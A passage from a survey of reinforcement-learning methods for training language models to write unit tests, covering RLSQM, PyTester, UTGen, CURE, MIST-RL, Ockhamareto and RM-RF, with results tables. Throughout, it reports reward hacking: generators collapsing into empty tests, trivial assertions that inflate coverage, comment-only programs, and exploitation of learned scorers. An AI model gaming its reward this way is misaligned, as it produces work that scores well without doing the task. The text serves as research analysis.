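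Steenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that the analyser could have supplied the reward directly. They give three reasons for training a reward model to imitate it: the model could later also learn from human feedback, it can learn to combine several measures, and it can estimate a score for code that the analyser cannot parse. In these experiments, however, the analyser had already defined every reward, including the sums and the −1 for tests that do not parse.

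The analyser will find an `if` in any test that contains one, however unusual the test is. The reward model only predicts the answer from the tests it has seen, and PPO moves the generator towards tests the reward model has not seen, where its predictions may be wrong. The team checked that the reward models' errors on validation data were close to zero, but this is limited reassurance because the generator in Pang and colleagues' Sudoku experiment learned to exploit a scorer that was almost always right on test examples.

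As a safeguard, the team chose each run's checkpoint by measuring the properties of tests written for validation methods, although one passage of the 2024 version says that it used the reward model's predictions. The team did not train a generator directly on the analyser's scores, so the benefits and drawbacks of adding the reward model are unknown.

### Results

The best model in the 2024 version was rewarded for calling the focal method and for avoiding conditional logic and exception handling. The team tested it on methods from projects not used in training and compared it with the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

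| Share of tests | Base Codex | Fine-tuned | RLSQM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid syntax | 86.6% | 88.4% | 99.6% | 90.9% |
| Assertion | 73.4% | 84.9% | 96.5% | 81.2% |
| Focal call | 72.9% | 80.0% | 90.8% | 90.5% |
| Repeated assertion | 2.77% | 1.49% | 0.55% | 0.56% |
| Conditional or exception handling | 2.56% | 0.23% | 0.03% | 2.51% |

The largest gain over base Codex was in assertions, 23.2 points before rounding. Steenhoek and colleagues write that RLSQM beat GPT-4 on all five of these measures, but the two models are practically level on repeated assertions. RLSQM's lead of 0.3 points in focal calls could also easily be chance, since GPT-4 wrote only one test for each of about 3,100 methods.

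GPT-4 stayed well ahead on documentation. It included a comment in 77.6% of its tests and a descriptive name in 23.1%, compared with 19.5% and 10.7% for base Codex. RLSQM's models scored lower than base Codex on both. The team estimated that running the fine-tuned Codex would cost less than half as much as running GPT-4, which was its practical argument for RLSQM.

A test that doesn't parse counts as having no assertion and no focal call, so better syntax automatically raises the other figures. Dividing each figure by the share of tests that parse removes this effect.

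| Share of the tests that parse | Base Codex | Fine-tuned | RLSQM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | 84.8% | 96.0% | 96.9% | 89.3% |
| Focal call | 84.2% | 90.5% | 91.2% | 99.6% |

On this view, supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the gains in assertions and focal calls, and reinforcement learning added less than a point to each. Reinforcement learning mainly made the generator finish its tests. This is useful because developers can't use incomplete tests, but it is different from learning what a good test contains. When GPT-4's tests parsed, they almost always called the focal method.

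Reinforcement learning reduced the two smells further. Repeated assertions fell by about two thirds, even though the best model's reward did not include them.

### Six rewards with much the same effect

Before combining properties, the team had trained a separate model for each of the six. Steenhoek and colleagues give the full results in the 2023 version:

| Rewarded property | Valid syntax | Assertion | Focal call | Comment | Descriptive name |
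|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 88.4% | 84.9% | 80.0% | 15.3% | 5.2% |
| Assertion | 99.4% | 92.8% | 91.4% | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Focal call | 98.8% | 95.2% | 90.9% | 6.6% | 4.4% |
| Comment | 99.1% | 94.4% | 92.8% | 5.2% | 4.1% |
| Descriptive name | 99.5% | 95.8% | 89.7% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| No repeated assertion | 99.0% | 94.8% | 91.7% | 7.3% | 3.1% |
| No conditional | 97.0% | 92.7% | 84.8% | 9.4% | 4.6% |

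Rewarding focal calls produced more assertions than rewarding assertions did. The team attributes this to how often the two occur together. In 34% of cases, the focal call is inside an assertion, as in `Assert.AreEqual(2.5, Stats.Median(values))`, so a reward model that learns to give the call a higher score may also learn to do so for the assertion around it.

This may explain the difference between those two runs, but it can't explain the rest of the table. Assertions rose by at least 7.8 points in all six runs, including those rewarded for comments and names. The model rewarded for comments made the most focal calls and wrote only a third as many comments as before. For each of the six properties, at least one model rewarded for something else did better than the model rewarded for that property.

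All six rewards penalised invalid syntax, and that penalty probably accounted for most of the effect. Among tests that parse, the share with an assertion was 96.0% before reinforcement learning and between 93% and 97% after every run. It was lowest in the run that rewarded assertions. The team did not train a model with a reward for syntax alone, which would have been the natural control, much like the constant reward that Choshen and colleagues used in translation.

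The syntax penalty may also be why comments declined. Steenhoek and colleagues attribute the decline to the fine-tuned starting model, which already wrote fewer comments than base Codex, and to the difficulty of switching from code to English at the right moment. But they also report that badly tuned runs produced comments that never ended, which made the test invalid. A generator that loses a point for each such comment could learn to avoid comments altogether.

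### Collapse and combined rewards

The team had to stop many of the runs early to keep them from failing. Some generators fell into *mode collapse*, producing a narrow range of outputs, such as one empty test after another. Others lost every property except the one being rewarded. When the team skipped the supervised stage and applied RLSQM directly to base Codex, training was unstable and the generator often repeated assertions or comments, or wrote empty tests.

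The team doesn't say which rewards led to empty tests, but the scoring rules favor them under any reward for avoiding a smell. Empty tests are also short, so they are unlikely to contain syntax errors. Codex had seldom written empty tests, but training can make a rare fault common, as it did with off-target translations.

The KL penalty was too weak to prevent this. With a coefficient of 0.02, the simplest form of the penalty would take about 0.09 points from a test that had become a hundred times as likely, while each property was worth a full point. The team relied on choosing a good checkpoint instead.

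It tried two ways of rewarding several properties. With *combined* rewards, the generator earns points for all of them at once. These are the results for the best pair and for three larger sets that include it:

| Rewarded together | Assertion | Focal call | Repeated assertion | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal call, no conditional | 96.5% | 90.8% | 0.55% | 0.03% |
| The same pair and no repeated assertion | 92.9% | 92.8% | 0.85% | 0.08% |
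| The same pair and assertion | 88.0% | 76.1% | 0.78% | 0.42% |
| All four | 89.8% | 84.7% | 1.19% | 0.21% |

Adding an assertion reward to the best pair of rewards lowered assertions by 8.5 points and focal calls by almost 15. Steenhoek and colleagues say such losses usually occur when the generator moves too far from its starting point while raising the predicted reward. That would be overoptimisation of the reward model, which using the analyser's exact score instead might have avoided. They suggest that the result with all four rewards was weak because the generator kept producing tests with a fairly high reward and stopped finding better ones.

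With *sequential* rewards, the team trained the generator on one property and then on another. In half of the 12 orders the team tried, the second property ended up worse than when it was rewarded alone. Gains from the first stage could also disappear. All three models that first learned to avoid repeated assertions repeated them in at least 2.4% of tests after the second stage, close to the rate for base Codex. The best order was focal calls followed by no conditionals, the same two properties as the best combined reward.

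The winning model was the best of 28 that the team compared on the same test methods, so part of its lead may be luck. The team sampled 100 tests per method to reduce noise, but that does not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

### Well-formed tests and working tests

Steenhoek and colleagues did not measure whether the tests compile, pass or find bugs, or how much code they cover. They left this to future work because other researchers had concentrated on those measures and neglected maintainability. They cite studies in which test smells were associated with tests that were harder to understand, and with production code that developers changed more often and that had more defects.

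The argument has some force for assertions and focal calls, because a test that never calls a method directly is unlikely to check it properly, and a test without assertions can catch little except a crash. But the evidence on smells is mostly correlational, and careless teams may write both smelly tests and faulty programs. *Test Smell Detection Tools* (2021) also found no consensus on how to measure smells and warned that studies may get different results with different tools. No one asked developers whether RLSQM's tests were easier to read or maintain.

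Later work on programs shows that a model rewarded only for form can stop writing working code. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes *REAL*, a method in which a static analyser supplies the reward directly. In early experiments that rewarded only quality, the generator learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments. The researchers then compared a static reward, a reward for passing unit tests and the average of the two. In the next table, a program is clean if a type checker finds no missing annotations, mismatched types or similar problems.

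| Reward | 0.5B model: correct | Clean | 7B model: correct | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 21.8% | 59.0% | 15.8% |
| Unit tests | 25.1% | 17.3% | 66.7% | 15.0% |
| Static analysis | 4.4% | 99.8% | 56.5% | 94.4% |
| Both | 30.6% | 95.6% | 66.7% | 92.3% |

With the static reward alone, almost all of the smaller model's programs were clean, but the number of correct ones fell by more than three quarters. The larger model's correctness fell by only 2.5 points. Adding unit tests to the reward prevented the loss of correctness and left the programs only slightly less clean. RLSQM's tests may have had a large or small drop in correctness, and only running them would have shown which.

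A static reward does not always make code less correct. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, used GRPO to train four code models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With a reward from static checking, all four gained 0.3 to 2.1 points on LiveCodeBench, though one fell from 88.4% to 85.4% on HumanEval. Rewarding valid syntax alone changed little for the two models that write from left to right, but it lowered the HumanEval score of DiffuCoder, which fills in hidden tokens in flexible order, from 65.2% to 49.4%.

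They also found that every sum of rewards they tried lowered DiffuCoder's HumanEval score. Introducing the rewards in stages, and moving to the next stage only after the generator had reached a set score, recovered most of the loss.

Another approach improves the form of tests after they are written. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) describes UTRefactor, which prompts a language model to rewrite existing tests. Across six Java projects, UTRefactor reduced detected smells from 2,375 to 265. Coverage did not change for the tests that still passed. RLSQM has no comparable check on how the tests function.

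*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey by Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), recommends execution as the main reward for test generation. It warns against adding rewards together in a way that lets a high proxy score make up for failed execution, and suggests granting the proxy's points only to outputs that pass. RLSQM already treats syntax this way, since a test that does not parse earns −1 whatever else it contains. If a test also had to call the focal method and contain an assertion to earn points for avoiding smells, an empty test would earn nothing.

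## Unit tests rewarded for the faults they catch, 2024–2026

RLSQM rewarded tests for their form without running them. Running a test also shows how much of a program it executes and whether it would detect a fault.

### Coverage and mutation score

Suppose a function decides whether someone is an adult:

```python
def is_adult(age):
    return age >= 18
```

*Coverage* is the share of lines or branches that the tests execute. The single test `assert is_adult(30) == True` executes the only line of `is_adult`, so coverage is already 100%.

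*Mutation testing* makes small deliberate changes to the program. Each change produces a faulty copy, called a *mutant*. A test *kills* a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant, and the *mutation score* is the share of mutants that at least one test kills. Here are three mutants:

| Program | Result for age 30 | Result for age 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, `age >= 18` | True | True |
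| `age > 18` | True | False |
| `age == 18` | False | True |
| `age <= 18` | False | True |

The test with age 30 kills the last two mutants, for a mutation score of two thirds. A second test, which expects true for age 18, kills `age > 18` and raises the score to 100%. Coverage doesn't reflect this improvement because it was already 100% with the first test. If someone deletes the assertions and leaves only the calls to `is_adult`, coverage stays at 100% but the mutation score drops to zero, since nothing compares the results with the right answers.

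The score depends on which mutants the tool creates. The tests for ages 30 and 18 kill all three mutants here, but both would also pass if the function returned true for everyone. A tool that also changes numbers by one would create `age >= 17`, which only a test with age 17 can kill. No test can kill `age > 17`, because it behaves exactly like the original for ages in whole years. Such *equivalent mutants* keep the score below 100% however good the tests are.

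### When the code under test is wrong

Both measures treat the original program as correct. If the programmer mistakenly wrote `age > 18` instead of `age >= 18`, a correct test expects true for age 18 and fails, while a wrong test expects false and passes, as with the faulty `median` function earlier. A generator rewarded for passing tests then learns to write the wrong test. Rewarding it for killing mutants makes this worse, because one mutant of the faulty program is the correct version, and the generator earns credit when the wrong test kills it.

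Software engineers call whatever determines the right output an *oracle*, and the difficulty of finding one the *oracle problem*. Researchers can avoid it during training by using problems that already have a correct program or a good set of tests.

### PyTester

Takerngsaksiri, Charakorn and colleagues (2024), in *PyTester*, trained a model to write tests from a description alone, so that developers could have tests before they write the code. They fine-tuned CodeT5, the model that CodeRL had used, on human tests from the APPS benchmark. Then they applied PPO with a KL penalty and ran each output against APPS's reference solution. The reward could include three components:

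- *syntax*: 2 points if the tests parse, −2 if they don't
- *execution*: 2 points if every assertion passes, −0.3 if one fails, and a larger penalty for a crash
- *coverage*: up to 2 points for the share of the reference solution that the tests execute, but only if they all pass

The team trained a model with each of the seven possible combinations. In the results below, an output passes only if all its assertions pass.

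| Reward | Outputs that pass | Coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 35.6% | 34.4% | 26.9% |
| Syntax | 82.7% | 79.5% | 61.0% |
| Execution | 75.7% | 73.0% | 56.3% |
| Coverage | 86.9% | 82.0% | 56.5% |
| Syntax and execution | 83.5% | 80.3% | 61.3% |
| Syntax and coverage | 84.4% | 81.0% | 61.5% |
| Execution and coverage | 67.8% | 65.4% | 51.0% |
| All three | 81.7% | 78.3% | 58.8% |

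The team chose the model trained on syntax and coverage, which beat GPT-3.5's mutation score of 54.3%. But the model rewarded for syntax alone scored within half a point of the chosen model, and that reward requires no reference solution and no code execution. Much of the improvement probably came from the model finishing its output, as with RLSQM. The fine-tuned model tended to repeat assertions and stop partway through one, which invalidated everything before it. When the team counted only the first three tests of each output, the fine-tuned model's mutation score rose to 40.2%, and PyTester's lead over it shrank from 34.5 points to 20.1.

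Rewarding coverage alone produced the tests that executed the most code, but their mutation score, which measures how many faults tests catch, was 5 points below the best. The other differences are harder to interpret. Rewarding execution and coverage together did worse than rewarding either alone, which suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs.

Most of PyTester's remaining failures, about 11% of its outputs, were tests that ran but expected a different result from the one the reference solution returned.

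### Revealing inputs and right answers

A useful test needs an input that exposes the fault and the right answer for that input. In *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) found that models that do better at one tend to do worse at the other. Inputs that expose faults are often edge cases, whose answers are harder to work out. In the age example, a 30-year-old is clearly an adult, but the answer for 18 depends on whether the description reads "at least 18" or "over 18".

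They measured this with Qwen2.5 7B on 170 programs that small models had written with subtle mistakes.

| Method | Input exposes the fault | Expected answer is right | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for any valid test | 26.3% | 57.3% | 13.5% |
| Ask for a test that breaks the program | 39.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% |
| UTGen | 42.0% | 58.0% | 20.2% |

UTGen uses supervised training, so it has no reward. It starts with a problem and its reference solution, and has a model introduce a fault into the solution. It then samples inputs, keeps those on which the two programs give different outputs, and takes the expected output from the reference solution. After training, the model needs only the problem description and the suspect program to write a test. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way produced both an input that exposed the fault and the correct output for it 34.7% of the time, slightly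 more often than GPT-4o without special training (33.3%).

Prasad and colleagues then had the 32-billion-parameter model repair the 170 programs with and without the tests. It fixed 32.9% without tests, 40.6% with tests from the prompt that asked it to break the program, and 45.3% with UTGen's tests. It fixed only 22.9% with tests from the prompt that asked only for validity, so using poor tests can be worse than using none.

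A test with a wrong expected answer can lead a model to change correct code. To reduce this risk, the team sampled eight answers for each input and used the most common one. With UTGen's tests, removing this vote cut the 7-billion-parameter model's repair rate on a larger set of programs from 37.5% to 26.2%, below the 30.8% it reached with ordinary tests and no vote. UTGen's harder inputs were therefore an advantage only when the vote was there to correct the answers. These ablations tested the repair procedure and did not examine how UTGen was trained.

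### Training the coder and the tester together

UTGen needs a reference solution for every training problem. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CURE, a method intended to avoid this requirement. CURE trains a single model to write both programs and tests. For each problem, the model writes several programs and tests, and every program runs on all of these tests and on a set of trusted tests that came with the problem. A program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes, and a program that passes them all counts as correct.

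The reward for a generated test depends on how it sorts these programs:

- If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

Suppose the model has written two correct versions of `is_adult` and three wrong ones: `age > 18`, `age > 21` and one that always returns true.

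| Test | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 gives True | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 2 |
| 17 gives False | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| 30 gives True | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| 18 gives False | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 | −2 |
| 30 gives "yes" | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

A simpler rule would reward any test that all correct programs pass. It would treat the top three tests as equally good, and Wang and colleagues warn that it would encourage trivial tests. CURE's rule does not penalize the nonsensical last test, because a test that every program fails does not change which program looks best.

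The rule follows from a calculation about voting, in which the program that passes the most generated tests wins. Let *a* be the chance that a generated test is right, *b* the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and *c* the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test. With enough tests, the vote reliably favours correct programs over wrong ones if

μ = a(1 − b) − (1 − a)c

is positive, and CURE's reward is an estimate of μ for each test. If *a* is 0.7, *b* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.1, μ is 0.25. In a yes-or-no problem, a wrong test expects the only other possible answer, which is also what a program gives when it errs on that input, so *c* can be much higher. At 0.95, μ is slightly negative, and adding more tests makes the choice worse.

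Wang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 4,500 problems. Accuracy rose by 5.3% at the first attempt, and by 9.0% when the model wrote 16 programs and 16 tests and the program was chosen by vote. These figures combine the effects of training the coder and the tester. Using the trained tester as the only source of reward for another model gave results close to those from trusted tests.

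The team describes CURE as needing no ground-truth code, but *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, points out that the trusted tests are also a form of reference. If they omit age 18, a program that checks `age > 18` counts as correct. A test for 18 then fails that program and can no longer earn a positive reward, so gaps in the trusted tests discourage the tests that would fill them.

UTRL, also from 2025, trains a coder and a tester against each other. The tester is rewarded for tests that catch mistakes in the coder's programs, and the coder is rewarded for programs that pass those tests. With no other constraint, the tester could always win by writing tests that expect wrong answers, like "yes" in the table. *LLM-Based Test Generation* notes that UTRL's training still depends on reference programs. *RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small Qwen model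 trained with UTRL wrote better tests than a supervised model and outperformed GPT-4.1.

*ATGen* (2025) describes a similar contest, in which GPT-4o-mini supplies the faulty programs. A test counts as a successful attack only if a reference solution confirms its expected answer and the faulty program fails the test.

### Rewards for tests that find nothing

A test writer can earn some rewards without finding faults. The simplest way is to write a trivial assertion such as `assert is_adult(30) is not None`, which executes the whole function but passes on every mutant in the first table. *Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) leaves coverage out of its reward because rewarding coverage encourages such assertions.

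A coder and a tester could also make the same mistake. If both treat "at least 18" as "over 18", the faulty programs pass the tests and both models look successful. CURE guards against this by scoring programs only on the trusted tests. That safeguard is missing when CURE's tester is the only source of reward for another model, as in the team's later experiment.

Researchers have measured redundancy more carefully than the tests' other faults. For example, tests for ages 30, 40 and 50 all kill the same mutants. In *MIST-RL*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated 20 tests per problem with CodeRM-8B, the small test-writing model that Ma and colleagues had trained on good examples. The first five tests accounted for over 85% of the mutation score. About 60% of the later assertions checked parts of the program where earlier tests had already killed every mutant.

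### MIST-RL

Zhu and colleagues published MIST-RL in March 2026 to train such repetition away. It treats a test suite as a sequence and scores each test by what it adds:

- A test that fails on the reference program gets a penalty.
- A test that passes but kills no new mutant loses 0.5 · e^(t/10) points, where t is its place in the sequence.
- A test that kills new mutants earns points for each of them, with more for mutants in complex code. It also gets a small bonus for precise assertions, with a cap to discourage piling them up.

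If the tests for `is_adult` use ages 30, 18 and 40 in that order, the first earns points for killing two mutants and the second for killing one more. The third kills no new mutants and loses 0.67 points. In tenth place, such a test would lose 1.36. The exact balance between rewards and penalties is unclear, because the paper gives the weight of a new kill as both 3 and 1, and the penalty for a failing test as both −1 and −10.

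The team trained CodeRM-8B with GRPO, without a KL penalty. The table gives mutation scores on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | CodeRM-8B | Qwen3-14B | MIST-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 45.5% | 58.7% | 74.0% |
| MBPP+ | 61.1% | 66.5% | 70.3% |
| DS-1000 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 57.9% |

On HumanEval+, MIST-RL also wrote fewer tests than CodeRM-8B, 6.1 per problem against 7.6. In ablations on the same benchmark, rewarding every kill, new or not, lowered the mutation score from 74.0% to 65.1%. Without the growing penalty, the score stayed high but the average suite grew to 14.2 tests.

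One mutant shows the kind of test the reward encourages. The original program decides whether rotating a list can sort it, and the mutant skips rotations by exactly one place. CodeRM-8B tried lists such as [3, 4, 5, 1, 2], on which the mutant still gives the right answer. MIST-RL killed the mutant by trying [2, 1], which needs a rotation by one place.

### Ockhamareto

Under MIST-RL's reward, a test is worth adding if it kills even one more mutant. Developers, however, have to run, review and maintain every test. Huang and colleagues introduced Ockhamareto in August 2026 to weigh the value of a suite against its length. The model writes the whole suite at once, and its basic reward is

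0.2 × share of tests that pass on the reference program + 0.8 × mutation score

GRPO compares eight suites for the same function. A suite gets a bonus unless another in the group is at least as good on both reward and length and better on one of them. Shorter qualifying suites get larger bonuses. A long suite can therefore still earn a bonus if it kills more mutants than any shorter one, and the team does not have to decide how many mutants an extra test must kill.

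Ordinary GRPO would give every test in a suite the same advantage, as it does for every word in a translation. Ockhamareto therefore adjusts the advantage test by test. Suppose there are 100 mutants and three passing tests. The first test kills 40 mutants, the second kills 2 that the first missed, and the third kills no new ones. The average is 14, so the tests are 26 above, 12 below and 14 below it. Ockhamareto expresses these differences as fractions of the 100 mutants, halves them, and adds the results (+0.13, −0.06 and −0.07) to the advantages of the tokens in the respective tests. A test that fails on the reference program gets a penalty instead of credit for kills.

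Huang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and retrained MIST-RL on the same model. They counted only the first five tests in each suite. ULT contains functions from open-source Python libraries, and TestGenEval-Lite contains code from larger projects such as Django.

| Benchmark | Mutation score: untrained | Basic reward only | MIST-RL | Ockhamareto | Correct tests: MIST-RL | Ockhamareto |
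|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULT | 14.5% | 18.9% | 31.3% | 49.9% | 72.7% | 68.8% |
| HumanEval+ | 69.1% | 69.2% | 74.5% | 81.6% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| MBPP+ | 58.5% | 57.9% | 64.0% | 67.8% | 93.1% | 93.7% |
| TestGenEval-Lite | 16.6% | 13.6% | 18.4% | 23.1% | 85.0% | 57.6% |

Ockhamareto had the highest mutation score on every benchmark and used about three tests where MIST-RL used nearly five. The basic reward hardly helped on its own, and it lowered the score on two benchmarks. The length bonus and the test-by-test credit each made a large difference on ULT, where the score was 41.2% when only the bonus was added and 40.0% when only the credit was added. The credit made this difference even though a technical mismatch kept the team from applying it to about a third of the suites.

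The gains in mutation score came with more wrong tests. On TestGenEval-Lite, over 40% of Ockhamareto's tests failed on correct code, compared with 15% of MIST-RL's. Removing the test-by-test credit raised the share of correct tests on ULT from 68.8% to 77.1%. As model size increased from 4 to 27 billion parameters, the mutation score rose from 49.9% to 61.0%, but the share of correct tests fell from 68.8% to 60.1%. The basic reward gives correctness only a quarter of the weight of the mutation score, which may be too little for a developer who has to investigate every failing test.

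Huang and colleagues also asked how many tests a function needs. They sampled many suites for each of 100 functions and looked for the point after which extra tests added little. The median was three tests, with a range of one to 14. Neither a function's length nor its complexity predicted the number.

### Predicting the results without running anything

Mutation testing is slow because the tests have to run on many versions of a program. In January 2026, Bruches and colleagues proposed a learned substitute called RM-RF. It takes a source file, its existing tests and one new test, and predicts separately whether the new test will run successfully, whether it will raise coverage and whether it will raise the mutation score. The team ran about 21,000 examples in Java, Python and Go to get the true answers, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them.

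The team measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect model. On unseen projects, RM-RF scored 0.69 for success, 0.76 for coverage and 0.63 for mutation score, an average of 0.69, up from 0.59 before fine-tuning. On tests that newer models had written, its F1 for success fell to between 0.55 and 0.57, depending on the language. A version trained to predict the size of each improvement did better, at 0.61 to 0.64.

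Bruches and colleagues also compared the share of tests that RM-RF rated useful with the share that proved useful when run. To count as useful, a test had to succeed and raise coverage or the mutation score.

| Model that wrote the tests | All languages: run | RM-RF | Go: run | RM-RF | Java: run | RM-RF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36% | 33% | 67% | 41% | 7% | 27% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 30% | 27% | 52% | 34% | 2% | 13% |
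| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 27% | 17% | 41% | 1% | 14% |

The table doesn't support the team's conclusion that RM-RF can replace full test runs without losing accuracy. For GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder, the overall shares agree only because RM-RF underrates their Go tests and overrates their Java tests. It also rates Gemini's and GPT-5's Go tests equally, although GPT-5's were useful four times as often.

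RM-RF therefore shares the main weakness of learned translation scorers, which overrated kinds of output that were rare in their training data. Its predictions of success were worst for broken tests written by models, which made up less than 7% of its data. The team has not used RM-RF as a reward, so nobody knows how soon a generator would learn to exploit this weakness. Unlike a translation team, developers can check any prediction by running the test. They could use RM-RF to discard unpromising candidates and take the reward from real runs.

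The speed advantage also depends on how long the tests take to run. A larger version of RM-RF scored all the team's samples in under three hours, while building and running the projects took several days. But for single functions, Huang and colleagues cut the time to score a suite from about 110 seconds to one second by preparing the mutants in advance.

### From mutants to real bugs

Mutants are artificial, so a model could learn to catch altered operators without getting better at finding programmers' mistakes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues could not check this for PyTester because APPS has no record of real bugs. Some evidence does favor mutants over coverage. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which the mutation score tracked the detection of real faults more closely than coverage did. Bruches and colleagues describe a tool at Meta that used mutants to guide a language model. Engineers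 accepted over 70% of its tests, many of which improved the mutation score without raising line coverage.

Zhu and colleagues tested MIST-RL on real mistakes by using its tests to choose among ten programs that Llama 3 8B had written for each HumanEval+ problem. The chosen program was correct for 48.8% of the 164 problems, compared with 45.7% when CodeRM-8B wrote the tests, a gain of five problems. With 20 programs to choose from, the gain was two. MIST-RL's lead was much smaller here than in mutation score, where it had been 28.5 points ahead of CodeRM-8B on the same benchmark.

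The best evidence comes from Ockhamareto. For a benchmark of competition problems, Huang and colleagues replaced the mutants with incorrect programs submitted by human contestants. Ockhamareto's tests rejected 44.6% of these programs, compared with 32.4% for MIST-RL's tests and 11.6% for the untrained model's. Only 14% of the untrained model's tests were correct, so much of the improvement over that model came from writing valid tests. Ockhamareto's lead over MIST-RL has a different cause, since Ockhamareto's tests were correct slightly less often (61.5% against 64.1%).

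How far such results apply to a developer's own code depends on what the model sees when it writes the tests.

| Method | Trusted during training | Shown to the test writer |
|---|---|---|
| PyTester | reference program | description |
| UTGen | reference program | description and faulty program |
| CURE | trusted tests | description |
| UTRL | reference programs | description |
| MIST-RL | reference program | description and program |
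| Ockhamareto | reference program | description and program |

MIST-RL and Ockhamareto were always given a correct program during training, so they could learn to take the expected answers from the code. This suits regression testing, where the code works now and the tests are meant to catch faults introduced later. If the code already contains a bug, taking answers from it would reproduce the oracle problem, because the tests would treat the buggy output as correct. MIST-RL's experiment with Llama's programs partly covers this case, because the model wrote tests for programs that were often wrong. But the experiment relied on a vote among several test suites, which isn't possible for a developer with one program and one suite.
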